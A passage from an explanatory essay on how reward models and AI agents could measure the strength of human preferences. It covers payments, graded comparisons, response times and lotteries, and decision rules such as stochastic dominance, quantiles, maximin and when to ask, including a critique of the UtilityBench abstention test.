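The theorem applies only when a developer always gives the same answer about the same pair. This assumption removes the inconsistency that a Bradley–Terry model uses to infer distances. Whitfill and Slocum distrust that inference because near-unanimous choice rates do not reflect how much is at stake, and because most pairs in real datasets have only one judgment. The case against learning distances from comparisons rests on these practical problems as much as on the theorem.

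### Asking what the better response is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's alternative is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgments, on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming an amount added only 6–10% to the time a comparison took. If the stated payment is *w*, training minimises

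[*r*(*x*, better response) − *r*(*x*, worse response) − *w*]².

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss sets a finite target for the score gap even from a single judgment. The target gap for a $5 payment is five times the target gap for a $1 payment, whichever prompts the two pairs come from.

A model trained on the payments predicted payments for new pairs with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than a model trained on comparisons alone. The two errors should have been similar if the payments were pure noise or if the comparisons already captured the same distances. However, the first model had an advantage because only it was trained to predict payments. The result is evidence that the payments contain information missing from the comparison model's scores, but not that they are the right distances.

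A better test comes from a different experiment, in which two models each responded to the same three prompts. Annotators compared the two responses to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Suppose an annotator would pay $5 for model A's response to one prompt and $1 for model B's response to each of the other two. Training on comparisons favours B, which wins two prompts out of three, but training on payments favours A, by $5 to $2.

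In 401 such cases, training on payments selected the annotator's preferred model 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for training on comparisons. The two methods selected different models in 48 of these cases, where training on payments was right 91.67% of the time and training on comparisons 33.33%. (These figures add up to more than 100% because either model counted as right when the annotator was indifferent.) The same people supplied the payments and the overall judgments, so the experiment tests whether a person's payments add up to that person's overall judgment. They usually did, which is good evidence that the amounts reflect strength of preference.

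In full training on the payment data, the model trained on payments outperformed the model trained on comparisons mainly on pairs with larger payments. It favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of new pairs, against 51.1% for the model trained on comparisons. When the researchers weighted each pair by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained on payments did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%.

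### How far can we trust the payments?

The annotators never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments, but it concerned other goods. Several annotators judged the same small set of pairs, and their answers matched only about 67% of the time.

The method also assumes that utility is linear in money. This is reasonable for chatbot answers worth a few dollars, but not for serious outcomes. If someone has $100,000 and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, an improvement they would pay $5 for is worth almost exactly five times as much as one they would pay $1 for. But an improvement they would pay $50,000 for is worth ln(100,000/50,000) = 0.693, and one they would pay $10,000 for is worth ln(100,000/90,000) = 0.105, a ratio of about 6.6. Wealth also limits what people can pay, so someone might offer everything they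 have to avoid losing a leg and the same to avoid death.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of those payments to make annotators comparable. This assumes that people have equally much at stake, as does scoring everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. For part of the dataset, they replace money with a reference improvement, which counts as 1, and ask annotators to value other improvements relative to it. That version needs no assumption about money, but it relies on people's ability to judge ratios, as Stevens's magnitude estimation did.

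Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the payments do not follow a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. That inference is doubtful, because the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the errors people make about a single pair. It allows the gaps to vary from pair to pair in any way.

### Grades of "better"

Many datasets already contain a measure of strength, because annotators choose between phrases such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". These grades rank the gaps between responses by size but don't give their ratios, so developers have often chosen the ratios by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several such schemes. The developers of Llama 2, for example, tried subtracting a number from the score gap before calculating the loss, from 3 for the strongest grade down to 0 for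 the weakest, so that stronger preferences required wider gaps.

Another scheme treats the four grades as choice rates of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. On the logistic curve, the strongest grade corresponds to a score gap of 2.94 and the weakest to 0.62, so no preference can count as more than 4.8 times as strong as a "negligible" one, even if one response is lethal. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* defends this approach, in which "slightly better" might mean a 60% preference. It appeals to the "wisdom of the crowd", the finding that the average of many people's numerical estimates can be very accurate.

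Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the boundaries between grades from the data. In their model, an annotator perceives a gap *s* with logistic noise, and gives a grade of *k* or lower with probability σ(ζₖ − *s*), where ζₖ is the upper boundary of grade *k*. Training adjusts the scores and the boundaries together. Once the model grades every training example correctly, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so the scale can grow without limit unless large boundaries are penalized.

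The researchers trained models on comparisons with seven grades, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better". On 448 test comparisons, one of these models predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best results from ordinary reward models, with grade boundaries fitted afterwards, were 16.1% and 48.7%. On validation data, which they also used to choose among versions of their model, their model scored about 55% and 85%.

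Predicting grades correctly does not establish the distances at the top of the scale, because the highest grade has no upper limit. For example, a harmful answer and a merely useless one may both be graded "significantly worse" than a good answer. Suppose the highest grade starts at a gap of 3 between two answers' scores, and an annotator gives that grade 95% of the time when the gap is 6 and 99.99% of the time when it is 12. A modest number of judgments is then not enough to distinguish the two gaps.

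The usual benchmarks would not reveal this problem either. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted the training labels by one grade, the average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better response, hardly changed because the boundaries had moved to compensate. This protects against raters who grade too harshly, but it also means a reward model can rank responses well after training on the wrong preference strengths.

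### Why fast choices suggest strong preferences

People usually choose more quickly when the options differ more, whether they are comparing the brightness of two lights or the appeal of two snacks. Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model, from 1978, offers an explanation. A person gathers evidence about two options, and the running total starts at zero. It drifts towards the better option at a rate μ, with random fluctuations of size σ. The person picks the better option if the total reaches *B* before it reaches −*B*, and otherwise picks the worse one. This gives

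chance of picking the better option = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2μ*B*/σ²)),

average time = (*B*/μ) × (2 × chance − 1).

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model if the drift rate is proportional to the gap in value. With *B* and σ equal to 1, the formulas give:

| Drift rate | Chance of picking the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
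| 8 | 99.99999% | 0.13 |

Doubling the drift rate from 4 to 8 has almost no visible effect on choices but halves the average response time. In principle, response times could therefore measure the gap between two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, where choice rates are least informative.

Response times are hard to use in practice, partly because they include reading, which can take much longer than deciding. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) notes that researchers have no agreed rule for converting a difference in utility into a drift rate, except that the drift should favour the better option. It also acknowledges that people choose quickly when one option is obviously better in every respect, even if the difference in utility is small.

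### What response times can prove

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' main theorem does not assume the drift-diffusion model. Suppose that *v*, the difference in utility a person feels between *x* and *y*, varies from one occasion to the next around an average. The person picks *x* when *v* is positive and *y* when it is negative, and decides faster the further *v* is from zero. Choice rates alone cannot establish which option has the higher average utility, because a person might slightly prefer *x* on most occasions and strongly prefer *y* on the others. By the theorem, *x* has at least as high an average utility as *y* if, for every time limit, the person picks *x* within the limit at least as often as *y*.

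To see why, let *k* be the size of difference that takes exactly time *t*. Within that time, the person picks *x* when *v* ≥ *k* and *y* when *v* ≤ −*k*. The condition therefore implies that P(*v* ≥ *k*) is at least P(*v* ≤ −*k*) for every *k*. The average of *v* is

∫ [P(*v* ≥ *k*) − P(*v* ≤ −*k*)] d*k*, for *k* from 0 to infinity,

which cannot be negative if the bracket never is. The argument uses no assumption about the shape of the noise or the exact relation between difference and speed.

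The same reasoning applies to a group. In the earlier example, sixty people would gain 1 unit from X and forty would gain 10 units from Y. If larger gains produce faster choices, most of the early answers favour Y and X takes the lead only later. The theorem then supports no conclusion, but the change of lead is a warning that the majority's choice may not have the higher total welfare. Using response speeds this way requires them to depend on welfare in the same way in both groups. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues liken that requirement to the assumption that units of welfare are comparable across people.

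If we also assume that the variation is symmetric around its average, response times can also rank the gaps by size. Suppose a traveller picks Cardiff over Dublin 80% of the time, and Cardiff's utility exceeds Dublin's by *m* on average. The traveller picks Dublin when the difference falls below 0, which happens 20% of the time. By symmetry, the difference is above 2*m* equally often, and those choices are the fastest quarter of the choices of Cardiff. The cutoff time for this quarter depends only on *m*, and it is shorter when *m* is larger.

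For other choice rates *p*, the relevant share of the choices is (1 − *p*)/*p*. Comparing these times across pairs shows which gaps are larger, even if some comparisons are noisier than others. The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for such differences in noise. If the set of outcomes is rich enough, the order of the gaps determines a cardinal scale, as in Suppes and Winet's theorem. But the method needs many answers about each pair, and the relation between the size of the gap and the speed of the choice must be the same for every pair.

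### Response times in happiness surveys

In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) apply this idea to Bond and Lang's objection that survey categories conceal how happy the people in them are. Among people who answer "happy" rather than "unhappy", those far from the boundary should answer faster. Group A is then happier on average than group B if, at every time limit, a larger share of A than of B has answered "happy" and a smaller share has answered "unhappy".

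To test whether response speed reflects intensity, Liu and Netzer surveyed about 8,000 people online. After each answer, such as "rather happy", they asked a follow-up question that separated the "very happy" from the "moderately happy". They adjusted for how quickly each person generally answers, using the time that person took to state their marital status. In 25 of 28 comparisons, people who chose the more extreme follow-up answer had answered the original question significantly faster.

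The effect is clear on average, but a single response time contains very little information about one person's feelings. In Liu and Netzer's regressions, the follow-up answer explained only about 0.5% of the variation in response times.

Response times often showed which of two groups had the higher average. This worked in every comparison for attitudes to risk and for satisfaction with work and social life, but often failed for patience. It never worked when the survey offered three answers, because someone in the middle category can be moving away from one boundary while approaching the other. Even where the method works, it does not measure how far apart the averages are. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the theory to other questions, including whether extra income adds less happiness as income rises.

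### Ranking comparisons by strength

Signals such as response time are too unreliable to treat as exact distances. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses only their order. It groups comparisons within which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all those by one annotator, and ranks them from the strongest preference to the weakest. Training then looks for scores whose gaps follow that ranking. For two comparisons with gaps *s*₁ and *s*₂, where the signal indicates that the first preference is stronger, training maximises

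*e*^*s*₁ / (*e*^*s*₁ + *e*^*s*₂ + 1) × *e*^*s*₂ / (*e*^*s*₂ + 1).

The 1 stands for an artificial item with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last and so pushes the real gaps above zero. If *s*₁ is 2 and *s*₂ is 1, the expression equals 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.22 but leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. If a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Ranking a comparison between poems against a comparison between programs can also help give the two kinds of prompt a common unit, though not a common zero.

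Kaufmann and colleagues also propose the Pearson Distance Correlation, which measures how well a model has learned distances. It correlates the true and predicted sizes of the gaps between random pairs of outcomes. It doesn't change if the scores undergo a positive affine transformation or if the model gets the direction of a preference wrong. A value of 0 means the model has learned nothing about distances, and 1 means the predicted sizes are proportional to the true ones.

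A high correlation can still hide an error that seriously affects decisions. If the true values are 0, 5 and 10 and a model gives 0, 25 and 100, the correlation is 0.91 when each outcome is equally likely to appear in a pair. Yet the model's values imply a break-even probability of 0.25 for the middle outcome, instead of the correct 0.5. Calculating the correlation also requires the true values, which researchers have only in simulations. In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's results with 61–83% of the data.

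For a test on real judgments, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared language models' responses and four people judged each pair. They trained reward models with different signals of strength and tested them on RewardBench 2:

| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2 compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
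| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | No useful signal |

The method also needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the Bradley–Terry model's final result when it used agreement as the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because the recorded time included other work: annotators also had to grade the strength of each preference, judge several qualities separately and justify their answers. Response times might work better with a simpler task.

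The 3.0-point gain is in choosing the better response, so it does not show that the distances became more accurate. Agreement is also an ambiguous signal of strength, because people may split evenly when they firmly disagree as well as when their preferences are weak. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling such answers does not recover a neutral "human preference".

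### Asking annotators about lotteries

No developer appears to have published a reward model trained on people's choices between lotteries. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying such choices in future work. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) aims for a reward function that expresses a person's preferences between lotteries over an agent's whole future, but its method learns from choices between stretches of behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues fitted scores to choices that included lotteries, but language models made those choices, and the scores described the models' own preferences.

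The change to the training method would be small. An annotator could choose between a middle response for certain and a lottery with probability *p* of the best response and otherwise the worst. If the annotator chooses the middle response, the loss would be

−log σ(*r*(middle) − [*p* · *r*(best) + (1 − *p*) · *r*(worst)]).

If one annotator, asked repeatedly, chose the lottery half the time when *p* was 0.8, the best-fitting score for the middle response would be 80% of the way from the worst to the best. The normal curve would give the same answer as the logistic one, because both assign a gap of zero to an even split. Lottery questions therefore depend much less on the link function than ordinary comparisons do. If many annotators each answered once, an even split would show only that half of them have a break-even probability below 0.8.

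Lotteries could also measure differences too large for ordinary comparisons. Suppose someone is indifferent between a paper cut and a 1% chance of a broken finger, and between a broken finger and a 1% chance of losing a leg, with no injury otherwise. If their preferences satisfy the independence axiom, a paper cut is as bad for them as a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a leg.

Errors multiply along such chains. The average weighting parameters that Imai and colleagues estimated from gambles for gains imply that people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 4%. If the same were true of injuries, the answers above would imply that a paper cut is about 1/590 as bad as losing a leg, not 1/10,000. Interviewers who use the standard gamble to value states of health face the same problem, so researchers would need to check annotators' answers using different probabilities and ways of presenting the risk.

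A more natural question, based on Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt experiment, would ask annotators to choose between two models before a random draw decides which of the three prompts they will send. This choice between lotteries would show how much a better response to one prompt matters relative to a better response to another. It would not show which situation is better to be in, because both models face the same chance of each prompt. To learn that, developers would have to vary the chances of the situations, for example by asking whether a 5% risk of a medical emergency with good advice is better than a 20% risk of a billing dispute with bad advice.

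## How should an agent choose when the distances are only partly known?

Developers who lack good data on distances often assume a spacing instead. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, do this in a test of whether language models decline to answer when a mistake would be costly. The test has 15,000 questions. Half have a definite answer, and a model should decline the other half, for example because the question leaves out necessary information. Language models acting as judges read the questions four at a time. They imagined an ordinary adult relying on a wrong answer, and picked the question where this would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these picks and turned each score into the cost of a wrong answer:

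*L* = 2 · exp(score − median score).

A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs *L*, and declining a question that has an answer costs 2. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so it should answer when

*p* ≥ (*L* − 2) / (1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is a break-even probability. The best outcome is a correct answer, the worst is a wrong answer, and declining falls in between.

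For a question with a score 2 above the median, *L* is about 14.8 and the threshold is 0.81. Halving the exponent keeps the questions in the same order of seriousness but lowers *L* to about 5.4 and the threshold to 0.53. A model that is 70% sure of its answer should therefore decline to answer under the original exponent but answer under the halved one.

Lei and colleagues justify the exponential by the Bradley–Terry model, in which exp(score difference) is the ratio of two items' strengths. But those strengths describe the odds of choosing one item over the other. If the fitted scores imply that judges would call one question more serious than another 88% of the time, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the formula treats a mistake on the first question as 7.4 times as bad. The judges agreed about which mistake was worse but did not say it was seven times worse. The exponential also makes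 the unit of the scores matter. Doubling every Bradley–Terry score normally leaves break-even probabilities unchanged, but here it squares every ratio between how bad two mistakes are. More consistent judges produce more widely spaced scores, so they would also make these ratios more extreme.

Twenty-five graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the language models' ranking. This correlation uses only ranks, so it would be the same with half the exponent or any other increasing formula, and it cannot show whether the exponential is the right one. The paper's sensitivity analysis varies the cost of declining, and the paper does not test the exponential in any of its six research questions.

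### Choices that every spacing supports

An agent can make some choices without knowing any distances. Suppose a traveller ranks four cities, from worst to best, as Amsterdam, Dublin, Bangkok and Cardiff, and can have one of two tickets to a random city:

| | Amsterdam | Dublin | Bangkok | Cardiff | Dublin or better | Bangkok or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
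| Blue ticket | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The red ticket has a higher chance of reaching each level of the ranking. Its expected score exceeds the blue ticket's by

0.10 × (Dublin − Amsterdam) + 0.20 × (Bangkok − Dublin) + 0.10 × (Cardiff − Bangkok).

None of these gaps can be negative, so the red ticket is better under every scoring that keeps the cities in the same order. Decision theorists call this first-order stochastic dominance.

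A small change to the lotteries can remove the dominance. If we move 11 percentage points of the red ticket's probability from Bangkok to Amsterdam, its chance of Dublin or better falls to 79%, just below the blue ticket's 80%. The red ticket would still be better unless the gap between Amsterdam and Dublin were more than nine times the gap between Dublin and Cardiff. But the ranking doesn't rule that out, so neither ticket dominates. First-order dominance can also never settle a choice between a middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst.

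Second-order stochastic dominance settles more choices by assuming diminishing returns, which for money means that each extra pound is worth no more than the one before. Suppose someone can have £40 for certain or a coin toss between £70 and nothing. The test in *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance* (2023) starts at the lowest amount and adds up how much more likely the coin toss is than the certain payment to fall short of each amount. Up to £40, the coin toss has a 50% chance of falling short and the certain payment has none, so the total rises to 0.5 × 40 = 20. Between £40 and £70, the certain payment always falls short and the coin toss does so half the time, so the total drops by 0.5 × 30 = 15. The total never falls below zero, so anyone with constant or diminishing returns should take the £40. If the prize were £100, the total would end at −10, and the choice would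 depend on how fast the returns diminish.

A scale of preference strength can replace money in this test if we know that the person is relatively risk averse. The traveller in the earlier sections had strengths of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.56 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. Bangkok for certain therefore dominates a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which averages 0.50, but not a 60% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, which averages 0.60. This traveller refuses the second gamble, but a relatively risk-neutral person with the same strengths would accept it. The test is unsuitable for anyone who is drawn to risk.

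### A partial ranking of the gaps

Often we know something about a few of the gaps between outcomes and nothing about the others. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, developed a method for this situation. It starts from a ranking of outcomes, which may leave some pairs unranked, and a ranking of whichever gaps the person can compare. One option dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high on every scale that respects both rankings. If the probabilities are also uncertain, this must hold for every probability that the evidence permits.

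This approach reduces to first-order dominance if we can't compare any gaps, and to ordinary expected utility if our comparisons fix an interval scale (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*).

A computer can check for dominance by searching for the scale least favourable to an option. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the chances of outcome *i* under two options, it minimises

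Σ *u*ᵢ · (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)

over all the scales that respect the two rankings. Everything we know about the scale takes the form of a linear equation or inequality, such as *u*(fair) − *u*(poor) ≥ *u*(good) − *u*(fair), so standard linear-programming software can find the minimum. The option with probabilities *p*ᵢ dominates if the minimum is zero or more.

Suppose the outcomes are disaster, poor, fair and good, and the agent can have the fair outcome for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of the good outcome and a 30% chance of disaster. Disaster scores 0 and good scores 1. We know that the step from disaster to poor is at least as large as the step from poor to good, so poor scores at least 0.5. We also know that the step from poor to fair is at least as large as the step from fair to good, so fair is at least halfway from poor to good and scores at least 0.75. The program minimises *u*(fair)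 − 0.7 and gets 0.05, so the agent should take the fair outcome. Without the second fact, fair could score as little as 0.5, the minimum would be −0.2, and neither option would dominate.

Comparisons like these can also limit the risk of catastrophe an agent should accept. Suppose ten outcomes are ranked from best to worst, and each step down is at least as large as all the steps above it combined. The top step is then at most 1/256 of the whole range, so the break-even probability of the second-best outcome is at least 0.996. Establishing this takes only eight comparisons of gaps, whereas a Bradley–Terry model would need thousands of judgments to separate near-unanimous choice rates.

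Jansen and colleagues suggest asking people which of two exchanges they would rather accept. The answers show strength of preference, so they can be used to evaluate gambles only if the person's vNM utilities rank the gaps between outcomes in the same order, which the traveller's do not. Asking about coin tosses instead avoids this problem, because if someone satisfies the vNM axioms, their choices rank the utility gaps directly.

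Whether one option dominates another doesn't depend on what other options are available, whereas a third option can reverse a comparison of average ranks. *Contributions to the Decision Theoretic Foundations of Machine Learning and Robust Statistics* (Jansen, 2025) collects applications that include comparing machine-learning algorithms on several measures of quality when only some of those measures have meaningful distances. Requiring dominance is cautious, so it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

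### Ranking options by a single quantile

An agent that must choose anyway could use a rule that needs only the order of the outcomes, such as picking the option with the highest median outcome. An option's τ-quantile is the lowest outcome for which the chance of getting that outcome or a worse one is at least τ, and the median is the quantile at τ = 0.5. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proved that ranking options by a quantile gives the same result under any increasing transformation of the scores, because each option's quantile is still the same outcome.

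Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives further reasons to take the rule seriously. A few extreme values can dominate an average but barely affect a median, which is useful if we distrust the most extreme scores. The choice of τ also expresses an attitude to risk, from extreme caution at 0 to extreme tolerance at 1. Rostek reports a result by the economist Christopher Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only way to value options using order alone without violating first-order dominance. A developer who wants to give each option a value of its own, and assumes nothing about distances, therefore has little left to choose except τ.

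Quantile rules handle small chances of catastrophe badly. An agent that maximises the median prefers a 60% chance of the good outcome and a 40% chance of disaster to the fair outcome for certain. Lowering τ to 0.01 makes the agent refuse that gamble, but it then ignores any disaster with a probability below 1%. It would accept a 0.9% risk of disaster to improve a fair outcome slightly, and if it did so in 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 60%. Yet it would refuse a gamble with a 98.9% chance of something wonderful and a 1.1% chance of something only slightly worse than fair. Rostek advises against the rule wherever the spread of outcomes is a concern.

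Manski identified another defect. A gamble with a 60% chance of the good outcome has the same median whether the other outcome is fair or disastrous, so the agent would be indifferent between the two gambles. Breaking ties by comparing other quantiles fixes this, but it doesn't help with the choice between the fair outcome and the 40% risk of disaster, because those medians differ.

Manski also studied a rule that maximises the chance of an outcome above some critical level. This suits an agent whose only aim is to avoid disaster, but such an agent would take the poor outcome for certain rather than a 99.99% chance of the good one with a 0.01% chance of disaster. If we raise the critical level so that only fair and good outcomes exceed it, the agent treats poor outcomes and disasters as equally bad. It would then prefer a 96% chance of the fair outcome with a 4% chance of disaster to a 95%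 chance of the good outcome with a 5% chance of the poor one.

### Choosing whatever is likelier to turn out better

Another rule compares options in pairs. It draws one outcome at random from each and favors the option more likely to give the better outcome. This rule too needs only the order of the outcomes. But in Kaufmann and colleagues' example of a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that is sometimes catastrophic, it favors the risky action whenever the chance of a good result is above 50%, so an agent using it would accept a 49% chance of catastrophe for a 51% chance of a trivial improvement.

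The rule can also go round in circles. Number the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and consider three options:

| Option | Outcomes | Usually beats |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 for certain | Long shot, 60% of the time |
| Hopeful | 60% chance of 4, 40% chance of 1 | Steady, 60% of the time |
| Long shot | 40% chance of 5, 60% chance of 2 | Hopeful, 64% of the time |

Each option loses to one of the others, so there is no winner. A maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory, solves this by choosing at random, with probabilities that make the mixture win at least half the time against any option. Here it picks Steady with probability of about 0.41 and each of the others with about 0.29. Each option's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Against any of the three options, the mixture wins exactly as often as it loses.

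If outcome 1 is a disaster, the mixture has a 12% chance of causing it, because Hopeful leads to disaster 40% of the time. Steady and Long shot never do. The chance would still be 12% if outcome 1 were merely disappointing.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same principle to a policy's responses. It has the best guarantee against losing average welfare when many people's comparisons are pooled, but whether it has the same weakness depends on what people compare. If they compare plans and can see the risks, they can reject a plan with a small chance of disaster, and their choices will reflect how bad the disaster would be. If they see only one outcome drawn from each plan, the plan that usually turns out slightly better will win, however bad its rare failures are.

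Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, went further and replaced numerical probabilities with a ranking of events by likelihood. Their method kept many of Savage's axioms, but they found that it either settled very few choices or led to very risky decisions. Lei and colleagues proved a similar limit for systems that rank answers by how likely they are to be correct and ignore how harmful mistakes would be. This ranking can lose an unlimited amount of value, because a single mistake can be arbitrarily harmful.

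### Guarding against the worst case

An agent can be cautious about outcomes or about scales. Caution about outcomes means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. This rule is called maximin, and it is the same as the quantile rule at τ = 0. Rostek notes that people who followed it would never drive or invest. Jansen and colleagues show that it can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse than another on every scale compatible with what we know.

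In a version of their four-city example, the first ticket goes to Amsterdam if it rains and Cardiff if it is dry, and the second goes to Bangkok if it rains and Dublin if it is dry. The chance of rain is at most 50%. The only gaps we can compare are Dublin to Cardiff and Amsterdam to Bangkok, and Dublin to Cardiff is the bigger improvement. The first ticket gains this larger improvement in dry weather and loses the smaller one in wet weather, and dry weather is at least as likely. It therefore has the higher expected utility on every permitted scale and at every permitted chance of rain. Maximin picks the second ticket because both its cities are better than Amsterdam.

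An agent that is cautious about scales works out each option's expected score on every plausible scale and chooses the option whose lowest expected score is highest. Jansen and colleagues define a rule of this kind, with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 on every scale. With those anchors, this cautious rule can encourage gambling. We saw that an outcome rated 5 out of 10 could have a break-even probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if people space their ratings somewhat unevenly, so its lowest possible score is 0.2. A gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst scores 0.3 on every scale, so the agent prefers it to a certain 5.

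Measuring from the certain outcome avoids this. The agent then asks by how much the gamble could fall short of that outcome, and accepts only if it never falls short on any plausible scale. With the same range of break-even probabilities, the rules give the following choices:

| Chance of the best outcome | Treat ratings as evenly spaced | Highest worst-case score on the 0-to-1 scale | Gamble only if every scale agrees | Ask if the scales disagree |
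|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Certain outcome | Certain outcome | Certain outcome | Certain outcome |
| 30% | Certain outcome | Gamble | Certain outcome | Ask |
| 70% | Gamble | Gamble | Certain outcome | Ask |
| 85% | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

Requiring every scale to agree protects the person from a bad gamble, but it can also make the agent reject a good one. If the true break-even probability is 0.5, an agent that turns down a 75% chance of the best outcome gives up, on average, a quarter of the distance from worst to best. The requirement also favours whatever happens by default, which may be reasonable if the default is safe, but not if a patient's condition will worsen without treatment. And it gives little protection if nobody included a scale on which the disaster is bad enough to rule out the gamble.

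### When is it worth asking?

An agent can use the linear program to find the minimum and maximum, across all plausible scales, of option A's expected score minus option B's. If the minimum is positive, A is better on every scale, and if the maximum is negative, B is. If the minimum is negative and the maximum positive, the better option depends on the scale, and the agent can ask the person. The most direct question is whether they would take the actual gamble. Asking about a different probability could also narrow the range of plausible scales and help with later choices.

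Jansen and colleagues instead propose asking the person whether small differences can be ignored. They assume that strictly ranked outcomes differ by at least some small amount δ, and that strictly ranked gaps do too. Raising δ rules out the most extreme scales, so the range of expected scores for each option narrows or stays the same. An analyst can raise δ until the chosen rule separates the options, then ask whether the person accepts ignoring differences smaller than δ. If the person says no, the method makes no decision. The question is easy to state, but few people would know whether 0.03 of the distance from their worst outcome to their best is negligible.

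Disagreement between the scales doesn't by itself justify interrupting the person to ask. Suppose every break-even probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is equally likely, and the person's answer would reveal the true one. For a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome, asking first would improve the result by an average of 7.5% of the distance from the worst outcome to the best. For a gamble with a 75% chance, the average improvement would be only 0.2%, because the agent would gamble without asking and would seldom be wrong by much. Even a 0.2% improvement may justify asking if the worst outcome is death.

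In UtilityBench, when a model should answer depends heavily on the penalty for declining. If that penalty is *C*, a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (*L* − *C*) / (1 + *L*). For the question with an *L* of about 14.8, that threshold is 0.94 if declining carries no penalty, 0.81 at the standard penalty of 2, and 0.43 at a penalty of 8. At the standard penalty, a model should answer every answerable question whose *L* is at or below the median, even if its answer is almost certainly wrong, because the penalty for a mistake is no larger than the penalty for declining.

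The penalty for declining also affects which model ranks best, because a higher penalty favours models that attempt more answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 62% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 62% for Sol, and had the higher overall score, at 0.82 to 0.73. Lei and colleagues found that the ranking of the 20 models they tested was fairly stable when the penalty was between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially at 16 or above.

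Telling models to consider the stakes does not reliably replace measuring them. When Lei and colleagues instructed four models to assess each question's risk before answering, one model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.75, but another's rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. Simply reminding the models that they could decline to answer helped all four.

A developer who doesn't know how large a penalty to assign to each interruption could limit the number of interruptions instead. Lei and colleagues prove that a limit on unnecessary refusals has the same effect as a fixed penalty for each one, where the penalty equals the value of allowing one more. An agent with a limited number of questions should ask them where the expected improvement is largest. But to choose between asking about an uncertain medical choice and an uncertain choice of restaurant, it needs a common unit for both, and separate rankings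 of the medical outcomes and the restaurants don't provide one.
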